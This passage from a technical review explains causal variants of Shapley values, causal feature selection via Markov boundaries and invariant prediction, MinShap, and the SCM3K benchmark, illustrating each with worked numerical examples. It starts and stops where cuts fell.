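Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect effects, whereas marginal values contain only direct effects. The direct effect is the change in the average prediction when a feature is set to its actual value and the distribution of the other unknown features stays the same. The indirect effect is the change that occurs because that distribution shifts in response. When x₁ influences x₂, the 0.4 for x₁ is entirely indirect and the 1.1 for x₂ is entirely direct.

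Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues only require the analyst to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The *shapr* software package (2025) calculates both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this kind of input.

### Giving the credit to arrows

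*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. It proves that its method is the only one that satisfies a version of the Shapley conditions adapted to graphs.

Suppose x₁ influences x₂, and write x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e, where e is everything else that affects x₂. In our case e = 0.7. The arrow from x₁ to x₂ gets 0.8, the arrow from e to x₂ gets 0.7, and the arrow from x₂ to the output gets 1.5. Any cut that separates the sources from the output crosses arrows whose values total 1.5. A cut next to the sources gives the asymmetric values, (0.8, 0.7), and a cut just before the output gives the marginal values, (0, 1.5). The diagram therefore contains both explanations, although with dozens of features it would be hard to read.

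Researchers still disagree about which of these methods is best. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects that causal Shapley values include orders in which an effect is set before its cause, which is not how the data arose. It also objects to asymmetric values because the credit they give x₁ doesn't depend on x₂. In our example, x₁ gets 0.8 whether x₂ is 1.5 or −3.

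### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Asymmetric values, causal values and Shapley Flow all divide up a model's prediction. Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022 to divide up the outcome itself. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives the value function as

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where Y is the real outcome.

Suppose a dataset records air pressure and the reading of a barometer that is always right, and a storm model uses only the barometer reading. On a low-pressure day the model forecasts a 60% chance of a storm, 38.5 percentage points above the average of 21.5%. The methods divide those points as follows.

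| Method | What it explains | Air pressure | Barometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the forecast | 0 | 38.5 |
| Asymmetric, pressure first | the forecast | 38.5 | 0 |
| Causal | the forecast | 19.25 | 19.25 |
| do-Shapley | the storm | 38.5 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values give the barometer half the credit because pushing its needle down would change the forecast. The barometer's do-Shapley value is zero because pushing the needle wouldn't change the weather. The asymmetric values agree with do-Shapley only because the dataset includes air pressure. If it didn't, all three methods that explain the forecast would give the barometer the full 38.5 points, while its do-Shapley value would still be zero.

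A do-Shapley value can be well defined but impossible to calculate. In the drug example, a dose 2 units above average has a SHAP value of −1 but a do-Shapley value of +2, the true effect. If nobody recorded severity, even someone who knows the graph can't calculate the +2 from data on doses and recoveries. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations* allows hidden confounders only if the effects can still be calculated from the graph and the recorded data.

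A do-Shapley value also doesn't always equal a total effect. The cigarette price gets only half of its total effect, as it does with conditional SHAP, because smoking is also in the calculation. Anyone who can calculate do-Shapley values already has the total effect, which is the change in v when only that feature is set. The total effect is more useful than the do-Shapley value to a government choosing a tax.

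The calculation is slow because there are many sets S, but a graph can shorten it. For example, once smoking is set, also setting the price makes no difference, so the two sets have the same value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses such overlaps to find exact values in time proportional to the number of sets with different values. With d features, that number ranges from d to 2^d, depending on the graph. The paper also proves that an analyst only needs to be able to work out the effects of setting one feature at a time, which makes do-Shapley values available in more cases.

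### Observing one feature while setting the others

None of these methods was designed for a model that predicts a disease from its symptoms. In the breakfast example, neither the glucose reading nor the carbohydrate influences diabetes, so do-Shapley values are zero for both. Those values are correct about causes, but the glucose reading is obviously informative about diabetes.

Causal Shapley values have the opposite problem. The patient with a reading of 129 after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate has a 99% predicted probability of diabetes. Setting the reading to 129 doesn't change the distribution of breakfasts, and the average prediction is then about 35%. Also setting the breakfast to 20 units raises the prediction by 64 points, so the small breakfast gets a value of +0.32. For a patient with the same reading after 100 units, the breakfast gets about −0.17, so a large breakfast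 still seems to protect against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", to remove this artefact. They treat the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. We observe the feature but set the context by intervention, so the contribution of feature Xⱼ in the context S is

E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

The usual Shapley weights then average these contributions over all contexts. Setting the glucose reading removes the arrows into it, so this collider no longer creates a false link between breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast gets a value of zero, and the reading gets +0.42, which still includes the benefit of correcting the reading for breakfast. Martin and Haufe prove that if the graph has no open path between a feature and the outcome, the feature's cc-Shapley value is zero.

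One drawback of the change is that the values no longer sum to the difference between the prediction and the average. The patient's predicted probability is 84 points above the average, but the cc-Shapley values total only 42 points. The change also adds computing time. With eight features, each feature has 128 possible contexts, and each context requires two fitted models.

A nonzero cc-Shapley value doesn't show that a feature is a cause. On the low-pressure day, air pressure gets 38.5 points, and the barometer gets 19.25 because its reading is informative on its own. The method removes false associations created by colliders but deliberately keeps those created by confounders and by effects of the outcome, because without them no symptom could get a score.

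Martin and Haufe tested the method in three settings:

- **Random linear systems.** They generated 3,000 systems with eight features each and measured how the coefficient of one feature changed when a second feature joined as context. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its value without context. Setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm learned the graphs from the data, which had the non-normal noise that the algorithm needs.
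- **Body mass index and diabetes.** In the simulated example where ordinary Shapley values had the wrong sign for BMI, cc-Shapley values had the right one.
- **Proteins.** They took a published causal graph of eight proteins, fitted a model of each protein given its parents, and analysed data generated by those models. The protein PKC, whose ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, regained its slight positive association with the target protein.

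Only the BMI test has a known causal effect to compare with, and it checks only the effect's direction. The other two tests use each feature's individual association with the outcome as the standard. The results confirm that cc-Shapley removes collider bias, as the theory predicts, but they don't measure how accurately it recovers causal effects.

For BMI and the breakfast, the cc-Shapley value equals the score the feature would get on its own. When causes work in combination, the method improves on scoring features one at a time. For example, the two light switches still get +0.25 each when the light is on.

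### Learning the graph from data

Most of these methods require someone to supply the graph. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns it from the data instead. One algorithm finds the arrows, and another estimates the strength of each. The effect along a path is the product of the strengths of its arrows, and a feature's total effect is the sum over all its paths to the outcome. The method calculates Shapley values with an interventional value function and multiplies each by the feature's share of the total effects, ignoring signs. It then rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

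A feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph gets a value of zero by construction, even if the model relies on it heavily. This mixes up the two targets, because the values add up to the model's prediction but the weights describe the outcome.

The rescaling can also reverse the signs of the attributions. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + 3x₂, where the features are independent and average zero. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1/3, the output is 1 and the ordinary Shapley values are 2 and −1. If the learned graph is correct, the weights are ¼ and ¾, so the weighted values are 0.5 and −0.75. These add up to −0.25, so the rescaling multiplies them by −4 to make them sum to the output. The final values are −2 and 3, both with the wrong sign.

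Ng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. In one, smoking and stress increase both coffee consumption and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee has no effect on that risk. They used ordinary SHAP values from a model without coffee as the ground truth.

| Feature | Ground truth | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Asymmetric | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
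| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 5.94 | 2.16 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.91 | 0.26 |
| Coffee | none | 0.00 | 1.95 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Causal SHAP came closest to the ground truth, with an error of 0.017 against 3.92 for Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation that ignores correlations between features. These figures are sums of squared errors for smoking and stress, although Ng and colleagues label them root mean squared errors.

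In the other dataset, diet and sleep affect cardiovascular risk through BMI. Causal SHAP again had the lowest overall error, but it gave sleep an attribution of 2.24, while the ground truth was 3.64. Shapley Flow was closer for sleep, at 3.93, but much too high for diet.

The choice of ground truth is defensible here because smoking and stress are independent and nothing confounds their effects. But an analyst who trusts the learned graph could get the ground-truth values more simply, by dropping coffee, retraining the model, and running ordinary SHAP.

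Ng and colleagues also used two medical datasets, one on irritable bowel syndrome with 368 people and one on colorectal cancer with about 22,900. Nobody knows the true effects in these datasets, so they ran an insertion test, which gives a model one feature at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how well the model separates patients from healthy people. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 for irritable bowel syndrome and Kernel SHAP 0.855 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.627 and 0.626. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were about 0.015 to 0.03. The test also favors features that predict well, so a ranking that put symptoms first could score higher than one that put causes first.

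Comparing attributions with known causal effects is a better test. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) does this for random graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. But its main benchmark supplies the true equations behind the data, so it can't show what happens when the graph is wrong.

### What if the graph is wrong?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that any errors in the graph carry over into their results. Suppose an analyst reverses one arrow in the storm example, so that the barometer influences air pressure, which influences storms. The barometer's do-Shapley value then rises from 0 to 19.25 points. The recorded data fit both graphs equally well, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

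Learning the graph from data doesn't remove this problem. Causal SHAP and cc-Shapley both assume there are no hidden variables. In the customer-renewal simulation, a hidden variable, product need, makes reported bugs correlate with renewals, and an algorithm that assumes nothing is hidden could mistake that correlation for an effect.

Rozenfeld replies that ordinary SHAP also makes causal assumptions, without stating them. The earlier argument that conditional values average over both directions of influence holds for asymmetric values. It doesn't hold for the causal values of Heskes and colleagues, which average (0.2, 1.3) over the two directions. Heskes and colleagues do prove a similar result, that causal Shapley values equal marginal values if hidden common causes explain every correlation between the features, and equal conditional values if all the features influence each other.

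An analyst who reads ordinary SHAP values as statements about the world is already assuming a causal graph, and usually an implausible one. Few people would argue that season and temperature influence each other, or that neither influences the other. An explicit graph lets other people find such mistakes, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them true, and a score labelled "causal" may persuade readers who would have doubted an ordinary one.

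A sensible precaution is to calculate the values under every graph that experts consider plausible. In the x₁/x₂ example, x₂ gets between 0.7 and 1.5, so its contribution is positive under all four graphs. The value of x₁ ranges from zero to more than half the total, so the data and the model alone are not enough to determine whether x₁ matters.

### Does explaining a model require a graph of the world?

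Janzing and colleagues would leave out the relations between features when the aim is to explain the model. Typing a different x₁ into the computer can't change the x₂ that the model receives, even if x₁ strongly influences x₂ in the world. The values are (0, 1.5) under all four graphs, so nobody needs to know which graph is right. This also limits Rozenfeld's reply, because marginal values make no hidden assumption about the world if people use them only to describe the model.

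Replacing the whole x₁ column with random numbers would not change any output, so a value of 0.4 or 0.8 for x₁ would mislead an engineer looking for the source of a faulty prediction. The zero for coffee in Causal SHAP could also mislead her, by hiding a feature that the fitted model may use.

Heskes and colleagues think such explanations leave out too much. They trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. Marginal values explain both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values give most of the credit to the season. Causal Shapley values divide the credit between season and temperature, and they explain the two days differently.

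They argue that this is closer to how people explain events, by comparing them with what would be normal in the circumstances. They cite psychological research in support but did not test their explanations on users. For someone planning how many bicycles to put out, knowing that a December day was unusually warm is probably more helpful than knowing which column the model used. That explanation is still about the predicted number of rentals, and it applies to the actual number only as far as the model and the graph are right.

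## How does causal feature selection work, and how does it differ from ranking by SHAP?

An analyst can also use a causal graph earlier, to choose the model's features. Few analysts have a complete graph, so most selection algorithms infer the part around the outcome from data. They test which features still carry information about the outcome when others are known. This approach is based on a theorem about the Markov boundary, which consists of the outcome's parents, its children and the children's other parents.

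### Why the boundary is the smallest sufficient set

A set of features is sufficient if no other feature adds information about the outcome once we know the set. According to the theorem, the Markov boundary is sufficient and every other sufficient set contains it, so it is the unique smallest one. The proof requires faithfulness, which rules out coincidental independences, and the Markov condition, which states that once we know a variable's parents, the variable is independent of everything except its descendants.

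Together, these assumptions mean that two variables are independent given a set of other variables exactly when that set blocks every path between them. Knowing a collider opens a path, while knowing any other variable on the path blocks it.

Suppose we know the value of every feature in the boundary and follow a path from the outcome to a feature outside it. If the path starts with a parent, the parent blocks it, because the parent's arrow points to the outcome and so the parent isn't a collider. If the path starts with a child and leaves along an arrow pointing out of the child, the child blocks it. If it leaves along an arrow pointing into the child from another parent, the child is a collider and lets the path through, but that other parent is also in the boundary and blocks it. Every path is blocked, so the boundary is sufficient.

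A sufficient set must contain every member of the boundary. It must include the target's parents and children, because nothing can block a direct arrow. It must also include the children's other parents, such as allergy in the lung cancer example. The set already contains coughing, a child of both allergy and cancer, and knowing about the cough opens the path between them. A set without allergy would therefore be missing information about cancer.

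*Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) states that the first half of the proof needs only the Markov condition. Without faithfulness, there may be several Markov boundaries. In the tyre example, either the distance driven or the odometer reading is sufficient on its own. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that the features common to all boundaries are the "strongly relevant" ones, which still add information when every other feature is known. The tyre example has none, because the distance driven and the odometer reading make each other redundant.

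A smallest sufficient set still exists when there are hidden common causes, but its contents change. *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) describes the boundary in graphs that allow for hidden common causes, where it also includes features connected to the outcome through a chain of colliders. For example, if a mercury barometer reads slightly higher in a warm room and the dataset leaves out air pressure, the boundary for storms contains both the barometer reading and the room temperature, although neither is a cause or an effect of storms.

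When the goal is to predict the average outcome, Wan and colleagues add the condition that every boundary feature shifts that average. A feature that affects only how widely outcomes vary belongs to the boundary but doesn't reduce the squared error.

### Why the boundary contains effects

A cause and its effect each help predict the other, so fatigue caused by cancer is evidence of cancer. The Markov boundary has to include such effects to be sufficient for prediction, so it isn't a list of causes.

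The other parents of the target's effects can be just as useful for prediction. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, give an example in which X and the outcome T are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third variable, Y, is their sum, capped at 1. X alone gives no information about T, but when Y is below 1, which happens half the time, X and Y together determine T exactly.

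An algorithm that finds the boundary may not identify which members are causes. If a dataset contains only smoking and cancer, a graph with an arrow from smoking to cancer fits the data exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed. A third variable sometimes reveals the direction. Smoking and genetics are independent in the example, but they become dependent among people with cancer. This pattern occurs only if cancer is a collider, meaning that both arrows point into it. If smoking and fatigue are the only features, no such pattern appears, and the analyst has to rely on timing or expert knowledge.

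### A search, step by step

Suppose X influences both Y, the outcome, and V, another feature:

Y = X + noise

V = X + noise

X and the two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. V has no effect on Y, but their correlation is 0.5. The search uses partial correlations, which measure how strongly two variables are still related after we subtract what a third variable predicts about each of them:

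r(V, Y | X) = (r_VY − r_VX r_YX) / √[(1 − r_VX²)(1 − r_YX²)]

1. **Test each feature alone.** X has a correlation of 0.71 with Y and V has one of 0.5, so both stay.
2. **Test X given V.** The partial correlation is 0.58, so X stays.
3. **Test V given X.** The numerator is 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so the search removes V.

The zero makes sense because subtracting X from V and from Y leaves only the two noise terms, which are independent. Without data on X, no test could have removed V.

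Partial correlations estimated from real data are never exactly zero. With 100 cases, the estimates are typically off by about 0.1, so the algorithm uses a significance test to decide whether to treat them as zero. At the 5% level, the test will wrongly keep V one time in twenty, so it would keep about 50 of 1,000 such features. The same test would miss a real parent with a partial correlation of 0.1 about five times in six. Partial correlations also detect only linear relations. Yu and colleagues list tests for other kinds, including kernel-based tests for nonlinear relations.

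### Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB and the PC algorithm

Grow-Shrink was the first published algorithm with a proof that it finds the boundary. It starts with an empty set and adds any feature that is informative given the features already in the set, until none are left. Then it removes any feature that the rest of the set makes redundant. In the lung cancer example, it might add yellow fingers first, then smoking, genetics, coughing and fatigue. Allergy is uninformative at the start but becomes informative once coughing is in the set, so the algorithm adds it on a later pass. Finally, it removes yellow fingers because smoking makes them redundant.

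Each test conditions on the whole current set, which takes a lot of data. A common rule, which Yu and colleagues cite, requires an average of at least five cases for every combination of values. If the set has ten yes/no features, and the outcome and the feature being tested are also yes/no, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, so the rule requires more than 20,000 cases. Aliferis and colleagues point out that Grow-Shrink therefore often has to stop before finding the whole boundary.

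HITON-MB needs fewer cases because it conditions on small subsets. It first looks for the outcome's parents and children:

1. Discard every feature that has no association with the outcome, and sort the rest by the strength of their association.
2. Add the features to a list of candidates one at a time. Drop any candidate that becomes independent of the outcome given some subset of the others.
3. Run the same search from each remaining candidate. If the outcome isn't among that candidate's own parents and children, drop the candidate.

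The third step removes variables that the earlier steps keep by mistake. Suppose the lung cancer data also record sore throats, which coughing and allergy both cause. We can show that a sore throat adds no information about cancer only if we account for both coughing and allergy. But the first step discarded allergy because it has no association with cancer on its own, so the sore throat stays on the list. A search that starts from the sore throat finds coughing and allergy and rules out cancer, which exposes the mistake. The original HITON-MB lacked this check. According to Yu and colleagues, Peña and colleagues showed that the algorithm could return the wrong set even under ideal conditions. Aliferis and colleagues corrected it.

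The algorithm then looks for the children's other parents. It finds allergy by searching from coughing, and puts it back into the set because allergy is informative once we know about the cough.

Aliferis and colleagues prove that the corrected algorithm finds the boundary if the data are faithful to a causal graph, no common causes are hidden and every independence test result is correct. The hallway light violates the first condition because neither switch on its own is associated with the light. HITON-MB therefore discards both switches in its first step, and Grow-Shrink never adds either. Wrong test results are probably a more common problem. In simulations with 200 features, Wan and colleagues found that HITON-MB recovered a little under half of the boundary on average.

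The PC algorithm learns the whole graph rather than the part around one outcome. It starts with a link between every pair of variables, then removes links between variables that are independent, first unconditionally, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Finally, it uses colliders to work out the direction of some of the arrows. It makes the same assumptions as HITON-MB, and one error can cause others. If it wrongly removes X's links to both Y and V in the example above, it will never test whether V and Y are independent given X, so V will look like a neighbour of Y.

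PC is also slow. Aliferis and colleagues wrote in 2010 that it could not usually handle more than a hundred variables. In *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications Using Multidata Causal Discovery*, Ganesh S., Beucler and colleagues (2023) use a faster variant called PC₁ to select features for storm forecasts. When 20 candidates remain, PC can test each one given any of the 969 sets of three from the other 19, while PC₁ tests it given only the three strongest. All of their candidates precede the outcome, so none can be an effect of it. But Ganesh S. and colleagues acknowledge that some common causes may be missing from their data, so some selected features may be spurious.

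### Invariant causal prediction

The methods so far look for independences within one dataset. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters and colleagues, 2015) instead compares data from several environments, such as hospitals, years or experimental conditions. If the environments don't directly affect the outcome, the relation between the outcome and its causal parents should be the same in all of them, while its relations with other features may change.

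Invariant causal prediction tests every set of features for this property. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) describes the usual test, which fits one model to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The method returns the features that appear in every set that passes.

In the earlier example, asbestos exposure causes lung scarring, which causes breathlessness. Suppose two equally large hospitals differ only in how much exposure varies between patients, with a variance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

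| Features in the model | Error variance, hospital 1 | Error variance, hospital 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 5 | fails |
| exposure | 1 | 1 | passes |
| breathlessness | 0.23 | 0.24 | fails |
| both | 0.2 | 0.2 | passes |

Exposure is the only feature in both passing sets, so the method selects it. Breathlessness predicts scarring much better, but the method correctly leaves it out.

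If the set of true parents passes the test, the output contains only true parents. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects that set at most 5% of the time, so the chance that the output contains a non-parent is at most 5%.

The drawback is that the method often returns too few features, or none. With a few hundred patients in each hospital, the test would probably not detect the difference between 0.23 and 0.24. Breathlessness alone would then pass, and no feature would be in all the passing sets, so the method would return nothing. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) explains that the method also returns too few features if the environments affect too few variables. It can find all the parents only if the environments affect each parent, or another variable which that parent directly influences.

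*Invariant Ancestry Search* presents a method for finding indirect causes as well as direct ones. It returns every feature that belongs to a minimal passing set, meaning a passing set that contains no smaller passing set. Invariant causal prediction returns only the features common to all passing sets. If the minimal passing sets are {1, 2} and {3}, invariant causal prediction returns nothing because the sets share no features, while the newer method returns all three features as direct or indirect causes.

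Both methods lose their guarantee if the environments directly change the outcome, for instance because one hospital diagnoses scarring more readily. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (Mey and Castro, 2024) partly relaxes this restriction by allowing the strength of a linear effect to differ between environments, as long as the parents are the same. Testing every set also takes too long when there are many features. One remedy is to first find the Markov boundary, which contains all the parents, and test only sets within it.

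### Selection by SHAP: rank, cut and refit

To select features with SHAP, an analyst trains a model on all of them, ranks them by mean absolute SHAP value, keeps those above some cutoff and trains a new model on them. In a variant called recursive elimination, the analyst drops only the lowest-ranked feature, retrains, ranks again and repeats. Neither procedure needs a causal graph or independence tests, but SHAP's theory gives no rule for choosing the cutoff.

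Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, asked whether this finds the right features. They analysed Shapley values in causal graphs where the correct answer is known, and reached three conclusions:

- Removing a feature with a high Shapley value doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse.
- Removing a feature with a low Shapley value can make them worse.
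- A feature's Shapley value doesn't show its causal relation to the outcome.

A farming example shows how all three can happen at once. Suppose rain and temperature are independent, each with a variance of 1, and both affect a farm's harvest, which equals their sum plus noise of variance 1. They also affect the neighbour's harvest, which equals the same sum plus separate noise of variance 0.25. The neighbour's harvest has no effect on the farm's. This time, let v(S) be the share of the variance in the farm's harvest explained by the features in S.

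| Known features | Share explained |
|---|---|
| rain, or temperature | 33.3% |
| neighbour's harvest | 59.3% |
| neighbour's harvest and rain, or neighbour's harvest and temperature | 60.0% |
| rain and temperature | 66.7% |
| all three | 66.7% |

The neighbour's harvest gets a Shapley value of 28.6%, while rain and temperature get 19.0% each. So the top-ranked feature is the only one that isn't a cause, and the only one we can remove without loss. An analyst who keeps the top two features loses either rain or temperature and explains 60.0% instead of 66.7%. Recursive elimination drops one cause, then the other, and ends with only the neighbour's harvest. An independence test would remove the neighbour's harvest first, because that feature adds no information when rain and temperature are known.

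An indirect cause can also outscore both direct causes together. Suppose a dial controls the hallway light's two switches, and each of its four equally likely settings almost always produces a different combination of switch positions. We can predict almost for certain whether the light is on from the dial alone, but knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help at all. The dial gets about two-thirds of the credit and each switch about one-sixth, although the dial affects the light only through the switches.

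These examples show that such cases are possible but not how common they are. They also apply less to marginal SHAP values. An ideal model of the harvest would just add rain and temperature, so the neighbour's harvest would have a marginal SHAP value of zero. More generally, any feature outside the Markov boundary has a marginal SHAP value of zero if the model has learned the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. With limited data, a fitted model usually gives redundant features some weight, so the analyst still has to choose a cutoff. Even a perfect model gives high scores to effects of the outcome.

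One advantage of SHAP ranking is that it takes the type of model into account. Suppose the outcome is X² plus noise, X is symmetrical around zero, and the dataset also has a slightly noisy measurement of X². The boundary contains only X, because the measurement adds nothing once X is known. But a linear model can't use X, and it predicts very well from the measurement. Aliferis and colleagues therefore call the boundary the best choice only for a model that can learn how the outcome depends on it, and only if the goal is to estimate the outcome's probabilities exactly.

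### MinShap: the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the contributions in the Shapley formula to detect redundant features. It takes a feature's smallest contribution across all the orders in which features can be added, rather than the average. If a feature adds nothing in even one order, the other features can replace it.

Their example is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences Y. X₁ has a variance of 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus noise with a variance of 1. The table shows how much each feature reduces the mean squared error.

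| Order | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three Shapley values are positive, but only X₃ has a positive minimum. It is the outcome's only parent and the whole Markov boundary.

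HITON-MB relies on a similar fact. If the data are faithful to a causal graph, only the outcome's parents and children stay informative whichever other features we know, so only they can make a positive contribution whatever order the features are added in. Zheng and Raskutti assume faithfulness and that no feature is an effect of the outcome, which leaves only the parents. If the features include effects, coughing will pass the test for lung cancer as if it were a parent. Allergy will fail, despite being in the Markov boundary, because it contributes nothing when it is added first.

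Their proof also assumes that a feature which adds nothing given some features will still add nothing when more are known, which isn't true in general. Room temperature adds nothing to a storm forecast on its own, but it does once we know the mercury barometer's reading. The final result still holds because the full set of features includes air pressure, which makes the temperature redundant again. If air pressure is missing from the data, MinShap will drop the temperature even though it improves the forecast.

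Trying every order is impossible with many features, so MinShap samples orders at random. Zheng and Raskutti prove that, with enough orders, the probability of selecting a redundant feature stays below a level the analyst chooses, such as 5%. The number needed depends on how many features are relevant. Suppose there are eight, and a redundant feature shares information with all of them. Its contribution is zero only if it comes after all eight, which has a one in nine chance of happening in each random order. The chance that it never happens is 39% with eight orders and 0.3% with 50.

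Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated problems with 20 features and 3,000 cases each. It identified the relevant features more accurately than Lasso, LOCO (which tests the effect of removing one feature at a time), and GCM (which predicts a feature and the outcome from the other features, then tests whether the prediction errors are correlated). It also selected more consistent sets across repetitions than LOCO and GCM. When they ran LOCO on many subsamples and kept only the features it selected repeatedly, it did about as well as MinShap on three of the four problems but took much longer. None of the competing methods ranks features by SHAP, so the experiments don't show how much MinShap improves on that usual procedure.

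Taking the minimum makes MinShap conservative. With small samples, it can miss a relevant feature because noise pushes one of the feature's many estimated contributions close to zero. LOCO and GCM did better with small samples. Zheng and Raskutti offer a less strict version that requires a feature to contribute in most of the sampled orders rather than all.

In a real dataset of 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements, MinShap kept four measurements, including alcohol and sulphates. A model using only these four predicted quality ratings about as well as models using the features that other methods selected. In a dataset of house values in 20,640 Californian districts, MinShap with a random forest kept only income, latitude and longitude. The mean squared error was 0.346, compared with 0.316 for the seven features that GCM selected, so MinShap had discarded features that improved the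 predictions.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Causal feature selection | Ranking by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which features still carry information when the others are known (boundary), or which ones influence the outcome directly (parents)? | How much does each feature contribute to this model's predictions? |
| Assumptions | For independence searches: faithfulness, reliable tests and, to read the result causally, no hidden common causes. For invariant causal prediction: environments that don't change the outcome directly. | None about causes, but the result depends on the fitted model, the value function and the cutoff. |
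| Output | A set of features, sometimes with the direction of the arrows | A ranked list that the analyst has to cut |
| Typical error | Misses weak causes and causes that work only in combination; keeps stand-ins for hidden causes | Keeps redundant features and drops ones that add new information |

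## Does training on causally selected features make predictions more accurate?

Suppose we train a model on a random half of a hospital's records and test it on the other half, so both halves come from the same distribution. The Markov boundary and the full set of features contain the same information about the outcome, so with unlimited data, a flexible enough model would predict equally well from either. If a model trained on the boundary predicts better in practice, it must be because it uses fewer features and so has less to estimate from limited data.

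This argument doesn't cover models that use only the causal parents. These models leave out symptoms and other effects of the outcome, so they can lose information that extra data won't restore.

### What a useless feature costs

The cost is easiest to calculate for ordinary least-squares regression. Suppose the features are normally distributed and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance σ². We fit a model with p features, including the whole boundary, to n cases. Wan and colleagues give the expected excess error:

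excess error = σ²p / (n − p − 1)

This is how much the mean squared error on new cases exceeds σ², the lowest error any model could achieve. The table shows it for σ² = 1.

| Training cases | 20 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

If 20 features form the boundary and the other 480 are useless, dropping the 480 lowers the total error from 2.00 to 1.02 with 1,000 cases. With 100,000 cases, it lowers the error by only half a percent.

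Useless features make predictions less accurate because their estimated coefficients are never exactly zero. With 20 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and 1,000 cases, each estimate is typically off by about 0.03, which adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error. With 500 features, we estimate 25 times as many coefficients from the same data, so each estimate is less precise and adds about 0.002.

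The formula applies only to least squares, whose predictions get much worse as the number of features approaches the number of cases. Other models shrink coefficients towards zero or ignore some features, so they lose less accuracy as features are added. The benefit of selection therefore has to be measured for each type of model.

### The SCM3K benchmark

Wan and colleagues did this with SCM3K, a benchmark of 3,450 artificial prediction tasks. "SCM" stands for structural causal model, a set of equations that calculates each variable from its parents in a causal graph, plus noise. Because the researchers generated the graphs themselves, they know the true boundary for every task.

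Each task has 1,000 cases and between 40 and 1,000 features. The graphs are random, and the equations come from six families, some linear and some nonlinear. Wan and colleagues ran six types of model on every task, once with all the features and once with only those in the true boundary, and compared the root mean squared errors on test data. Two of the models, TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks already trained on millions of artificial tasks. They read a new table all at once and make predictions without further training.

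| Model | Median error reduction with the true boundary | What the model does with useless features |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% | shrinks their coefficients but keeps them all |
| Ordinary neural network | 24% | takes them all as inputs |
| TabICL | 18% | takes them all as inputs |
| TabPFN | 12% | takes them all as inputs |
| XGBoost | 4% | often leaves them out when it builds trees |
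| Lasso | 2% | sets many of their coefficients to zero |

XGBoost and Lasso gain little because they already do much of the selection themselves. The gains for TabPFN and TabICL are more surprising, since users generally trust these models to discount irrelevant columns.

The benefit was small with fewer than 200 features and largest in wide tables where most features lay outside the boundary. The share of useless features and the type of model each explained about 22% of the variation in the benefit, while the family of equations explained about 1%.

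The benchmark makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of the share that are useless. In the tasks with up to 100 features, each variable is directly linked to 20% or 40% of the others on average, so the boundary often includes a large share of the features. In the larger tasks, each variable is directly linked to only 1% to 4% of the others. A real table with 50 features, of which only three matter, might therefore benefit more from selection than the small tasks suggest.

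The models also ran under a fixed protocol, without full tuning for each dataset. Careful tuning of the penalty might reduce ridge regression's 35% gain.

### When the boundary has to be estimated

Analysts with real data don't know the true boundary, so Wan and colleagues estimated it with three algorithms: Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB, and GES, which searches for the whole graph that best fits the data. They then trained the same models on the estimated sets and counted how often this beat training on the full set of features.

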